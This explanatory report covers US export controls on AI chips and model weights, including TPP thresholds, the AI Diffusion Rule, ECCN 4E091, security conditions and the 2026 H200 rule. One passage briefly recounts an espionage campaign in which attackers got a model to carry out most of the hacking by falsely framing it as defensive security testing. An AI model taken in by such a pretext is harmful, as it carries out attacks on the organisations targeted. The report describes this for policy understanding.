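# Export controls on advanced AI and the security standards for frontier model developers

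## How export controls work, and which parts of AI they can reach

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. They were extended to advanced artificial intelligence mainly through hardware. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of the chips that developers use to train and run large models. American officials have since tried to extend the same body of law to rented computing power, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who knows its architecture can use to run it) and the use of a finished model over the internet.

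Security standards for developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models are part of this subject because export controls on AI depend partly on developers' own security measures and customer records, which export law did not create. A licence requirement does not stop someone from stealing a model, and a ban on foreign users works only if the developer can tell who its users are.

### From the statute to a licence

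The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018), the act gave the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) a permanent statutory basis. Until then, the regulations had depended on an emergency-powers statute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR.

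The Act, codified in the chapter of the United States Code headed *Export Control Reform* (2019), defines "export" to include shipping or transmitting an item out of the country in any manner, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. An item is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes information, "in tangible or intangible form", that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. This definition can cover a blueprint or a conversation, but it is much less clear whether it covers a chatbot's answer. Congress also directed the government to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and acknowledged in the Act's statement of policy that unilateral controls are generally less effective for items that are widely available from foreign sources.

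An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment and components, D for software, E for technology). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090. In January 2025, BIS created 4E091 for certain model weights, classifying them as technology rather than software.

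Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination, the end user and the end use. The EAR sort destination countries into groups, such as Country Group D:5, which contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. For end users, the Entity List names organisations that officials have specific grounds to regard as a risk. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Under the end-use controls, an exporter has since 2022 needed a licence for certain items if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision (or 200 at 32-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet.

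When an export needs a licence, the outcome depends on the review policy, the standard by which officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should not. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, and under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason to refuse. A government can therefore loosen a control substantially without changing the list of controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did so in January 2026, when it moved some chips for China to case-by-case review. Licence exceptions go further and allow an export without a licence if the exporter meets set conditions, such as notifying BIS beforehand.

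### Foreign factories, foreign employees and letters to single companies

Factories outside the United States make most of the world's advanced chips, so a rule about American exports alone would miss them. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. Under the version for advanced computing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if it passes a product test and a destination test:

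- It is on the list of advanced computing items, and it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Testing equipment counts.
- The seller knows that the chip is going to one of the listed countries, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

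A sale between two foreign companies can therefore need a licence from the US government. The word "knows" weakens the rule, because a seller may not be covered if the buyer looks innocent and the seller has no reason to doubt it.

A deemed export takes place inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States exports it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. (The Bureau's explanatory page, *Deemed Exports*, uses the looser phrase "country or countries of nationality".) US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees do not count as foreign persons. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has therefore exported the design to China.

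Two limits on this rule matter for AI. It covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. It also concerns what a person learns, not what they operate. The University of Pittsburgh advises staff in *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* that a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without an export licence, but may need one to receive its technology or source code. By that logic, typing questions into a model looks like operating a machine, while receiving its weights looks more like receiving the technology. The question of whether access to a model can itself be an export became a practical one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered one developer to seek licences for such access.

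The "is informed" letter is the fastest of these tools. The Act directs the Commerce Department to maintain a process for informing persons "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence, and BIS can use it without publishing a rule. Under the 2022 supercomputer provisions, BIS may give this notice orally but must follow it with a written one within two working days. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received an "is informed" notice on 26 August 2022. According to the company's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*, the requirement applied immediately to exports of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. The trade lawyer McPherson (2022) identified section 744.21 of the EAR, which deals with military end uses, as the basis for the notices to Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

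It happened again fourteen months later, when BIS published new chip rules that were due to take effect in November 2023. Officials told Nvidia on 23 October that the rules already applied to several of its products, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The argument for acting this quickly is that customers can use any notice period to buy the products before the controls apply. An objection is that the process is opaque. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) asked the Commerce Secretary how BIS chooses which companies to notify, and why some seemed to get grace periods and carve-outs that others did not.

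### Measuring a chip

A chip control needs a line between ordinary and advanced chips that an exporter can find without asking anybody. BIS draws it with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips typically run twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the rate by the bit length usually gives the same result for both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the same product under a different name, with a threshold of 4,800. A chip reaches that threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Under the notes to the rule, the exporter uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If the chip works at several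 bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest product. The rate must be the one for "dense" matrices, without the speed-up that some chips get by skipping zeros.

That last note halves the figure for the Nvidia H100. The datasheet from NVIDIA lists a starred 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the larger version. According to a footnote in NVIDIA (2024), another edition of the sheet with rounded figures, starred values assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The dense rate is therefore about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The 8-bit calculation, 1,979 × 8, gives about the same product. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a product of 4,288, which is below the threshold, but the exporter can't choose which precision to count.

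TPP is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it measures only one property of a chip. A chip's usefulness for AI also depends on how fast it exchanges data with other chips and with its memory, and BIS has changed which of these it counts. In 2022 it counted the speed of the links between chips. In its January 2026 rule, it set ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

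On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first broad control on AI chips. A chip fell under 3A090 if it reached the 4,800 threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Exporting these chips to China required a licence, with a presumption of denial for most applicants, and a new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad. BIS also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. It cited military modernisation, including the design of nuclear weapons, and the surveillance of citizens as its reasons. It expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year. The new chip requirement did not cover deemed exports, so it did not require licences for foreign engineers at American chip companies.

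The double test exempted any chip with slow enough links, however powerful, and Nvidia sold two such models in China, the A800 and the H800. In its second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link-speed test and adopted TPP by name. It also added a measure of performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area, to stop buyers from getting the same power by combining more small chips. The rule now covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they were dense enough. For the weaker ones, the exporter could follow a lighter procedure, notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for an objection. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to many other countries to block resale through them, though with a presumption of approval for most buyers there. Commenters had complained that only a few specialists could understand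 the 2022 rule, and that foreign suppliers would make the sales it blocked. BIS disputed the first point but simplified the text. It told those who wanted longer notice that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Another rule, in December 2024, added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

### Four ways to obtain advanced AI

A rival that wants advanced AI can buy or smuggle chips, rent computing power, steal a model's weights, or use or copy a model through its interface. Export law is better suited to some of these routes than others, because someone would have to detect a different kind of activity in each.

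Export controls are best suited to chips, which are physical objects with a maker, a published specification and shipping papers, and are costly to make. Officials can identify a controlled chip with a simple multiplication of figures from its datasheet, but identifying the true buyer is harder. By 2023 BIS was citing credible public reports that Chinese companies bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it was worried about shipments through third countries. The rules therefore now consider where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are being sent. But officials issue a licence at the time of sale, and to stop smuggling they would have to find out where the chip is a year later.

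Rented chips stay where they are, so a customer in Shenzhen can use a thousand processors in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia without any item crossing a border to reach that customer. The same public reports described Chinese companies accessing and operating data centres abroad. BIS responded in 2023 by asking cloud providers for their views on know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier establishes who a client is and who owns it. Enforcing a control on renting would require identifying the person behind an account, and preferably also whether the rented machines are training a large model or processing a payroll. Only the provider can see either, and it has a commercial reason not to check carefully.

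Theft of model weights involves no transaction to inspect. The unauthorised transfer of controlled weights would break the law, but the prohibition would not stop a theft in progress. The developer's own security would have to detect the theft before the transfer is complete, since nobody can recall a copy. Possible signs include an intruder on the network, an employee who copies files without a reason, and an unusual flow of data out of the machines that hold the weights.

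Use of a model through its interface is the least like an export. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used an American model for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the group told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, then left an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. The group needed neither the chips nor the weights. To stop such use, a supplier has to know who the user is and recognise a harmful pattern in requests that may look innocent one by one. The same is true of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers. Even identifying users can be too difficult for a company. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users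 from domestic ones after the June 2026 order, so it switched off the two models concerned for everybody.

### Why weights are harder to control than chips

A model's weights are stored as a file. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and weights that anyone would be able to download. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The first copy is very expensive to produce, but further copies cost almost nothing, and someone who takes a copy leaves the original in place. Customs officers therefore can't deprive a sender of the weights by seizing a copy, as they can with a shipment of chips.

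The United States faced a similar problem with strong encryption software, which it classed as a munition in the early 1990s. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. The federal government investigated him but closed the case in 1996 without charges. That year it moved commercial encryption to the EAR, and in 2000 it substantially relaxed the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security still keeps a separate section in the regulations on the export of encryption source code and object code.

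The comparison holds for copying but can mislead in other respects. Zimmermann wanted his program to spread, but a company that sells access to a frontier model shares the government's interest in keeping the weights from spreading, at least until it decides to publish them. The EAR generally exclude published technology and software, which puts open-weight models largely out of their reach. Encryption also ran on any home computer, whereas a frontier model needs chips that the United States already controls. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need at least 35 of them to hold a model of Kimi K3's size at one byte per parameter, and far more to serve many users at once. Chip controls are therefore a second line of defence for weights, but a weak one, because a buyer who could never smuggle enough chips to train such a model might well manage to smuggle 35.

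Foreign availability did much to undermine the encryption controls, since the mathematics was public and programmers in other countries could write their own software. For AI, foreign availability was only partial in mid-2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of the tasks, while the best closed models did so on about twenty on average. This is only one benchmark, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, but it suggests that the closed models still had capabilities a rival could not get by downloading Kimi K3. The assessment also found that the gap was narrowing, and controls on closed weights become less useful as it closes.

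## The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licence for chips and model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the largest closed models, to any country.

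The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of China and other countries of concern. With the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also limited how many chips buyers in most other countries could accumulate. It argued that a developer needs a large cluster to train a frontier model, and pointed again to Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries.

The rule formally took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule's effects are still debated.

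### Country groups and chip quotas

BIS sorted countries into three groups. The most favoured group comprised the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau. All other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and the Gulf monarchies, fell into a middle group with limits on quantity.

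A company located and headquartered in an allied country could receive chips under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies based outside the allied countries, or rent them to such companies to train a model covered by the new control on model weights. Exporters had to send BIS this certificate only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

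Buyers in the middle group had several routes. The conversions below use the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

| Route | Who could use it | Ceiling in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | One buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | All buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, after assurances from the country's government | All buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
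| National validated end user | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

The low-volume limit applied to a buyer's combined purchases from all sellers, and exporters could not use the exception for sales through distributors. For ordinary licences, officials would presume approval until a country had used up its allocation, then refuse further applications. Another exception let private manufacturers hold chips for development, production or storage without using any quota, so that the rule would not disrupt supply chains.

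A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user. It accepted security conditions for its data centres in return for receiving chips without a licence for each shipment. By 2027 a single company with national status could have held 320,000 H100s in one country, more than six times the default allocation for the whole country, and several such companies could operate there. The country quota therefore did little to limit a country's total computing power. It did more to encourage companies to accept security conditions, which BIS gave as one of its purposes. BIS set the company allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected a developer to need for the most advanced models.

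Companies headquartered in the favoured group could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. BIS allowed such a company to place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured group, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 across the whole middle group.

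### ECCN 4E091, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed a new control on model weights because it considered them the hardest part of a model to replace. It reasoned that architectures are often public or easy to reverse engineer, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily. BIS used the number of operations in training as a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

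An exporter would have worked through these questions:

1. Did the model take at least 10²⁶ operations to train? Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.
2. Has the developer published the weights? Published weights were outside the control. So were private versions of a published model, if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the number in the next question, whichever was higher.
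3. Did the model take fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model? If so, it was outside the control.
4. Who will receive the weights, and where? BIS would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside the favoured group. Recipients headquartered inside it could use the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception in any country except Macau and those in Group D:5, if they stored the weights in a facility that met set security conditions.

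Because of the comparison with published models, the threshold could move:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and N

Here N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed figure applied. If a developer had then published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ would have become exempt from the control, on the reasoning that a rival would no longer have an incentive to steal it.

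N is much harder to establish than a chip's TPP because no datasheet lists it. BIS gave the job to the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, which were to compare models on widely used benchmarks. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to classify them. But more skilful developers can reach the same benchmark score with fewer operations, so the estimate of N would have depended on whose training methods the officials assumed.

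A country in the middle group could have reached the threshold by putting its default allocation into one cluster. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS meant the quotas to keep such countries behind the frontier, which it expected to move well past 10²⁶.

Weights trained abroad would still have come under American law. BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule that applied 4E091 to weights made outside the United States on chips subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large closed model on H100s near Paris would have needed a licence, or an exception, to send the weights anywhere. It could have used the exception to move them to its own data centre in Brazil, if the security there was good enough. If it had wanted to give them to a Brazilian bank, its licence application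 would have faced a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have removed these restrictions.

The rule imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an application or a programming interface (API), which BIS saw as the way for foreign users to benefit from advanced models without the weights being exported. It also exempted permanent employees of companies headquartered in the favoured group from the deemed export rule for weights, so an American developer would not have needed a licence to give a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff access to them. BIS warned cloud providers that if they helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer with a parent company outside the favoured group, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, since they might otherwise be aiding a violation.

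### Security as a condition of export

BIS had opened the validated end-user programme to data centres in October 2024, with security conditions attached. The Diffusion Rule was an early attempt to use such conditions to protect weights as well as chips. The text required a validated company to do the following, among other things:

- Cybersecurity: follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely, along with the related goals of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and keep logs of how people use the system, including through outside APIs and fine-tuning tools.
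- Storage of weights: keep 4E091 weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses, review every interface through which someone could reach them, and cap the rate at which data can leave through it.
- Physical custody of chips: agree a shipment plan with the supplier, use vetted carriers, guard against theft and tampering, check the stock on arrival, and report losses to BIS within 30 days. The company also had to wipe and dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.
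- Personnel: vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and run a programme against insider threats. For unescorted access, the company was to exclude people who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or for a party on the Entity List or a sanctions list. Former employees of private companies from those countries needed additional vetting.

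The most specific conditions applied to interfaces. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less at its permitted rate, the company had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined API and secure it against extraction. Extracting the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 in six months would require a rate of roughly 180 kilobytes a second. An ordinary home internet connection is much faster, so the stricter requirements would have covered almost any interface a data centre uses for serious work.

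Companies that broke the terms risked losing their status in one country or worldwide, and with it their supply of chips. This gave BIS leverage over companies that still needed chips, but it would have had none over a data centre that had all its chips installed and no plans to expand. The conditions were mostly practices to adopt, whereas RAND's security levels rank protection by the kind of attacker it should stop.

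The rule left a larger gap because export law covers only exports. A developer that kept its weights in an American data centre took on none of these duties, even though the most valuable weights were in the United States. As a result, the rule could have led developers to protect a copy in Norway better than the original in Virginia.

### The objections to the quotas

Chipmakers objected mainly to the limits on the middle group. Nvidia and AMD argued that countries might turn to China for AI technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for the AI they wanted.

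The rule partly addressed this objection by letting buyers of fewer than 1,700 H100s a year use the low-volume exception and larger buyers apply for validated status. China's ability to win customers would also have depended on how many competitive chips its factories could spare for export. Smith's complaint is harder to answer because it concerns reliability. A government planning a data centre for the next ten years has reason to worry about a supplier that has published its quotas only up to 2027 and will set later ones by annual review.

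Allied governments objected to the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group. The European Commission said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and its spokesperson described EU countries as an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The two criteria BIS had named for the list were a government's measures against diversion and an environment that would encourage companies to use AI in the common interest. These criteria do not clearly explain why Spain qualified and Portugal did not. A government left off the list could offer assurances, but this would at most have doubled its allocation.

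The Trump administration took up both complaints and added one about bureaucracy. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts that BIS, in announcing the end of the rule, said it would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. When BIS wrote the rule, it had estimated only about 800 extra submissions, but that figure excludes lost sales and the cost of securing data centres. Industry opinion was less uniform than the official statements suggest. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that some industry leaders praised the restrictions for keeping cutting-edge AI from American adversaries.

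### How much time a control on closed weights buys

One objection to 4E091 is that controlling closed weights keeps a capability from a rival only until someone publishes a comparable open model. BIS conceded this point when it excluded closed models that open ones had overtaken. The control's value therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the two estimates do not suggest a large change.

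If the benchmarks are a fair guide, a typical frontier model would have stayed under export control for about four months after its release. That is short for an export control. BIS gave exporters four months to prepare for the rule, and a year before the main security conditions for storing weights applied.

Four months probably underestimates the protection in some cases. A thief could take the weights before the developer releases the model, and the lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open model. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 also suggest a longer lag for cyber capabilities. BIS had cited cyber operations among its reasons for the control, so the longer figure may be more relevant.

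The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that delay alone was valuable because it gave time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time if they get early access to the model that finds them. Preparing for a new biological weapon would take much longer.

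The control also would not have stopped a foreign developer from training its own open model. Only the chip controls could slow that developer down. But 4E091 might not have burdened American developers much, since by BIS's assessment they already kept their best weights private and could still sell access abroad. It is best understood as a modest addition to the chip controls that could have given defenders some months of warning but could not have kept a capability from a rival for years.

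### Non-enforcement and what replaced the rule

On 13 May 2025, the week that President Trump visited the Gulf, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement. Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler promised to share AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS published three guidance documents the same day. WilmerHale describes them as warnings about the use of American technology to train and run Chinese models, the tactics of smugglers, and the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. The documents put companies on notice of facts that could trigger existing licence requirements, but created no new quotas.

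The announcement did not repeal the rule, which remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, the auditing agency of Congress, to determine whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The office issued its decision on 12 May 2026, but the regulations did not change. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found in a mid-year review that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule but was not enforcing it.

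In the meantime, the administration dealt with large buyers one at a time. During the Gulf visit it announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Each approval covered up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 has at least twice the TPP of an H100, so either approval was larger than the default allocation the Diffusion Rule would have given a whole country for three years.

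The department said that the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements but did not specify them in its announcement, so outsiders cannot compare them with the conditions in the Diffusion Rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, licences for Nvidia and another chipmaker, Cerebras, required the two Gulf states to match each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States.

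The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up in July 2025, promotes sales instead of limiting them. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government can support them with financing and diplomacy. Each package must include measures to secure its AI models, and exporters still need any licence that the EAR require. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the order does not prescribe particular safeguards, so these depend largely on what the companies propose and officials accept.

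The Commerce Department nearly issued the promised general replacement in early 2026, sending a draft to other agencies for review in late February. According to Tom's Hardware, the draft would have given quick approval to shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and let American inspectors in. A single organisation with 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have needed assurances from its government and had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

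The draft shared the worldwide scope, tiers and government assurances of the rule it was meant to replace, but it based the tiers on cluster size rather than a list of favoured countries. The department withdrew the draft in March. Days earlier, it had said it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", as reported in Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*.

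BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, in its remote access rule of November 2026. It released the text on 16 November, and the rule was to take effect on publication three days later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new rule replaces the licence requirement for the whole middle group with one for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

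## Conditional chip sales to China: the H200 rule of January 2026

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was leaving the Diffusion Rule unenforced, it also loosened chip controls on China. Since 2022, officials had reviewed most applications to send advanced AI chips there with a presumption of denial. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, they decide applications for some of those chips case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The best-known of these chips is Nvidia's H200, one generation behind the Blackwell chips Nvidia was then selling. Exporters still need a licence for every sale.

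### From the H20 to the H200

After the 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to stay just below the new limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 as well. The government reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips.

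President Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would receive a 25 per cent share. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

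The government collects the 25 per cent charge as a tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing on their way to China, as Tang and Tran explain. The charge is not in the January rule, but the rule forces the chips to take this route because its case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States and the testing has to take place there. The government probably charges for the chips on the way in because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that its officials are supposed to judge on security grounds.

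### Which chips and buyers qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if it is below both of these limits:

- total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000
- total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters especially for running a trained model, because the chip repeatedly reads the weights from memory as it produces an answer. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800, but its memory is faster, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of roughly 8,000 gigabytes per second.

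BIS did not cap the speed of the links between chips, although exporters must report it. Buyers can therefore combine H200s into large training clusters, which BIS had tried to prevent in 2022 with its link-speed test.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China and for chips shipped from a third country. The Chinese technology company Alibaba could therefore get a case-by-case review for a data centre in Hangzhou but not for one in Malaysia, even though American inspectors could visit the Malaysian site more easily.

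### The conditions, and how each could fail

The exporter has to certify that it meets the conditions below and provide supporting data for some of them. If it neither supplies the certificate nor commits to supplying it before export, the presumption of denial still applies to its application.

| Condition | How officials could check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing.** An independent laboratory based in the United States confirms the specifications of every shipment there, from a sample it chooses. | The laboratory's certificate, which BIS must receive before export | A sample can miss altered chips, and the test reveals nothing about where the chips go later. |
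| **Supply.** The sale delays no American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips and takes no factory capacity from American users. | Order books, delivery times and factory contracts | Officials would have to know what the exporter would have made otherwise. |
| **Volume.** Exports of a chip to China and Macau total at most 50 per cent of the computing power shipped in the same chip for use in the United States. | The exporter's sales records | An American buyer could move its chips abroad after they have counted towards the total. |
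| **End use.** The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no party is on the Entity List. | Ownership records, intelligence and site visits | A front company could buy them, or a civilian company could also work for the military. |
| **Customer screening.** The buyer describes how it will keep barred users from reaching the chips remotely. | Review of the written procedures, then audits | The buyer may not follow its own procedures. |
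| **Remote users.** The exporter lists the intended cloud customers that are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. | Comparison with the provider's accounts and access logs | The logs are in China, and a listed customer could be acting for someone else. |
| **Trained models.** A cloud provider does not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, or let barred parties use the resulting models. | Inspection of the provider's systems | A copied file leaves little trace outside those systems. |
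| **Physical security.** The exporter describes the security of the buyer's site. | Site visits | BIS set no minimum standard. |

The volume limit is cumulative, counted from the day a chip first went on sale in the United States. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let Chinese customers buy just under a million H200s, which implies American sales of about two million. The allowance would then grow slowly, because American data centres were already retiring the model. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero.

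The condition on trained models is especially hard to apply. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models. BIS did not explain whether such a company may publish the weights of a model trained on licensed chips, which would make them available to undisclosed users.

BIS promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certificates. Most of the evidence on testing, supply and volume is in the United States or with the exporter. The other conditions depend on what happens in China, where American officials have little power to inspect. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" blurs the line between commercial and military work.

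Screening may have failed before any chips left. The Commerce Department cleared a company called New Matrix, but reporters from *The New York Times* found an empty building at its address near Beijing. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions, and two analysts suspected that it was a front. This does not prove diversion, but visiting the address is one of the simplest checks available, and it would have raised doubts about the company before officials approved it.

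### How many chips China received

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to export to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That total is close to the estimated ceiling for the H200, although it includes AMD's chip as well.

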